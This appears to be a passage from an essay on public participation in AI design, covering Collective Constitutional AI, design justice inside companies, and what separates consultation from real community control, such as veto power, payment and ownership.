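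*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) argues that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected communities can directly shape a foundation model. One reason is that large companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. The other is that participation relies on local knowledge, while the model has to work everywhere. A teacher can predict what might go wrong with a tutoring program in her own classroom, but her experience helps much less if a company asks her whether an AI should prioritize being respectful or conveying clear intentions. Public ownership might remove the obstacle of corporate control, but the model would still have to work everywhere.

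AI developers pay outsiders to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. They also invite experts to try to make the model misbehave. Suresh and colleagues point out that the developers still decide what to do with the results.

The best-known attempt to give the public a larger role is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. As Suresh and colleagues describe it, a representative sample of 1,000 US adults voted on principles for a model to follow and could submit their own. Anthropic's developers trained a model on the principles with high agreement and dropped more controversial ones, such as those on whether the model should put individual or collective good first. OpenAI funded related projects through its Democratic Inputs to AI grants, some with representative samples and others with particular groups. Many of these projects gave no explicit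 guidance on how to use their findings.

A representative sample gives every member of the public the same chance of a say, and it is less likely than an open workshop to fill up with people who have degrees and free time. That seems a fair way to choose general rules for a model that almost anyone might use. But the sample included only US adults, and people in other countries use such models too.

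Random sampling also does nothing to centre the people most affected. Suppose 1% of adults are blind and rely on a model to describe their surroundings. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten of them. If those ten wanted the model to admit when it was unsure about an image, and everyone else preferred shorter answers, a simple vote would go 990 to ten against them. That would look like a strong consensus, even though a wrong description might lead one of the ten into traffic. Including 100 blind people by chance would take a sample of about 10,000.

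A developer could use both approaches by letting a public sample choose the general rules and giving a panel of blind users the power to delay an image feature until it met their standards. The panel would need to be larger or more carefully chosen than ten people who happened to answer a survey, but its members would be deciding about something they knew well.

Suresh and colleagues want most participation to happen closer to where people use the models. They compare a foundation model to the foundation of a building. Organisations in a particular field add a "subfloor" of shared data, tests and rules, and the "surface" on top is a specific tool, such as software that listens to medical appointments and writes the doctor's notes.

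For that tool, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, and Black midwives could help identify dangers that a general test would miss. Each clinic and its patients could then decide whether to use the tool, without repeating this work. In journalism, a union could negotiate with AI companies over the use of its members' articles, which a single writer has little power to do.

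These case studies are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed them with experts in each field. The plan gives people decisions they are well placed to make. However, the clinic's tool would still depend on a base model that its owner could change or withdraw. The journalists' union has the best answer to this, because it controls something the owner needs.

### The principles inside companies

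Because working inside companies is difficult, the Design Justice Network has tried to support employees. In the network's 2022 zine, Spitzberg and Pei describe a "Trojan Horse approach", which avoids words that colleagues might find alienating or threatening and offers exercises based on ordinary design problems. By July 2022, their group had held nine workshops with more than 800 participants. In a short paper on what it had learned, the group recommended checklists for personal reflection, finding allies, and mapping how a company makes major design decisions.

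Such a map could matter more than a checklist. If an insurer decides at a budget meeting in March what its app will do, claimants who join a workshop in June are too late to influence that decision.

Spitzberg and Pei warn that employees who promote design justice at work may become what the researchers Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf call "ethics owners", with the duty to improve things but no power to do so. They add that few people can take on this work as a second, unpaid job.

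Sloane and colleagues fear that companies will adopt the language of design justice without the practice. The Trojan Horse approach tries to introduce the practice without using those terms. This protects employees, but participants in a workshop designed not to threaten anyone may not ask whether the company should build the product. The group estimated that 80% of participants already knew some form of design justice. The zine doesn't report whether their companies changed any decisions as a result.

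Costanza-Chock makes larger concessions in *Directions for Future Work*. An inclusive project can share ownership and pay everybody fairly but still produce something useless, while a closed process can produce something people love. Limited time and money also force designers to balance including more people against finishing the product. Costanza-Chock considers these tensions "not fully resolvable" but not a reason to stop trying. That is reasonable as long as designers check the outcome as well as the process, since they could otherwise go on praising inclusive projects that help nobody. Costanza-Chock doesn't accept that design justice has to be slow, because a team can work quickly or slowly with any approach, and adds that if it does usually take longer, the extra time may be worth it.

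The paradox of pragmatic design, as Costanza-Chock calls it, is more troubling. Suppose a petrochemical plant pollutes the water of a fishing community downstream. A design team working with the community could distribute filters that remove much of the pollution from people's drinking water, or spend its money on a campaign to make the owners stop polluting. Filters would help sooner but might be a "Band-Aid". The campaign could end the problem but might fail, and people would be drinking polluted water in the meantime.

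Costanza-Chock suggests doing both if possible and, more generally, developing a radical proposal alongside each practical product. The example also shows a limit to community control, since the residents could lead the project, approve every detail of the filter and own the factory that makes it, and still have no power over the plant.

Some people therefore look for power outside the design process. *Digital Democracy from Below* (Reia, van Geuns and Bassoff, 2026) collects essays on less obvious ways to exercise democratic power, including government purchasing, tax treaties, and performance tests that users write themselves. A city could, for example, refuse to buy any scoring system that residents had not approved. Even a software company that ignored its own advisory panel would then need the residents' approval to make the sale.

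### What separates control from consultation

The difference depends on what people can do when the organisation disagrees with them. For a panel of claimants at the car insurer, it might look like this:

| | Consultation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| When claimants join | After the insurer has designed the app | Before it decides to build one |
| Who chooses the panel | The insurer's staff | Claimants, by election, or a lottery |
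| If the panel objects | The insurer thanks it and goes ahead | The launch stops |
| Payment | A voucher for each session | A wage, and a budget for independent advice |
| Who owns the result | The insurer | Claimants, alone or with the insurer |

A veto is the clearest test of power, but blocking a bad app doesn't get a good one built. The panel may also need its own advisers, like the planners Philadelphia's residents employed, to judge the app. If the insurer can dissolve the panel at will, it will probably do so the first time the panel uses its veto.

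Payment allows people on low incomes to take part and recognises their participation as work. It can also make them dependent on the organisation they are supposed to restrain. Bano's warning about donors who buy consent also applies to companies. A panel should therefore be paid the same whether it says yes or no, preferably under a multi-year contract.

Ownership can last longer than any manager's goodwill, but owning an app may give people less power than it seems to. In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, Balch (2024) argues that economic power dominates algorithms because large technology companies control the resources needed to make them. Meta, Google and Nvidia maintain or fund the most prominent free software for machine learning, and training a powerful model takes expensive hardware. A claimants' cooperative could own its app and still rent almost everything the app runs on.

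Many claimants may not want to own an app, because owners have to repair it, answer complaints and cover the losses. Delgado and colleagues don't assume that full ownership is always the right goal, and one of their interviewees pointed out that participants have lives to live. A veto is worth the trouble mainly when a system can cause someone to lose their income or custody of their child.

An outsider can check whether a panel has power by asking for a decision that it changed. If claimants have met for three years without altering a feature, a budget or a launch date, the insurer has probably not been listening. Occasionally, though, the insurer will have fixed problems beforehand because it knew the panel could block a launch. It could show this by publishing the plans it had before each meeting alongside what it eventually built.
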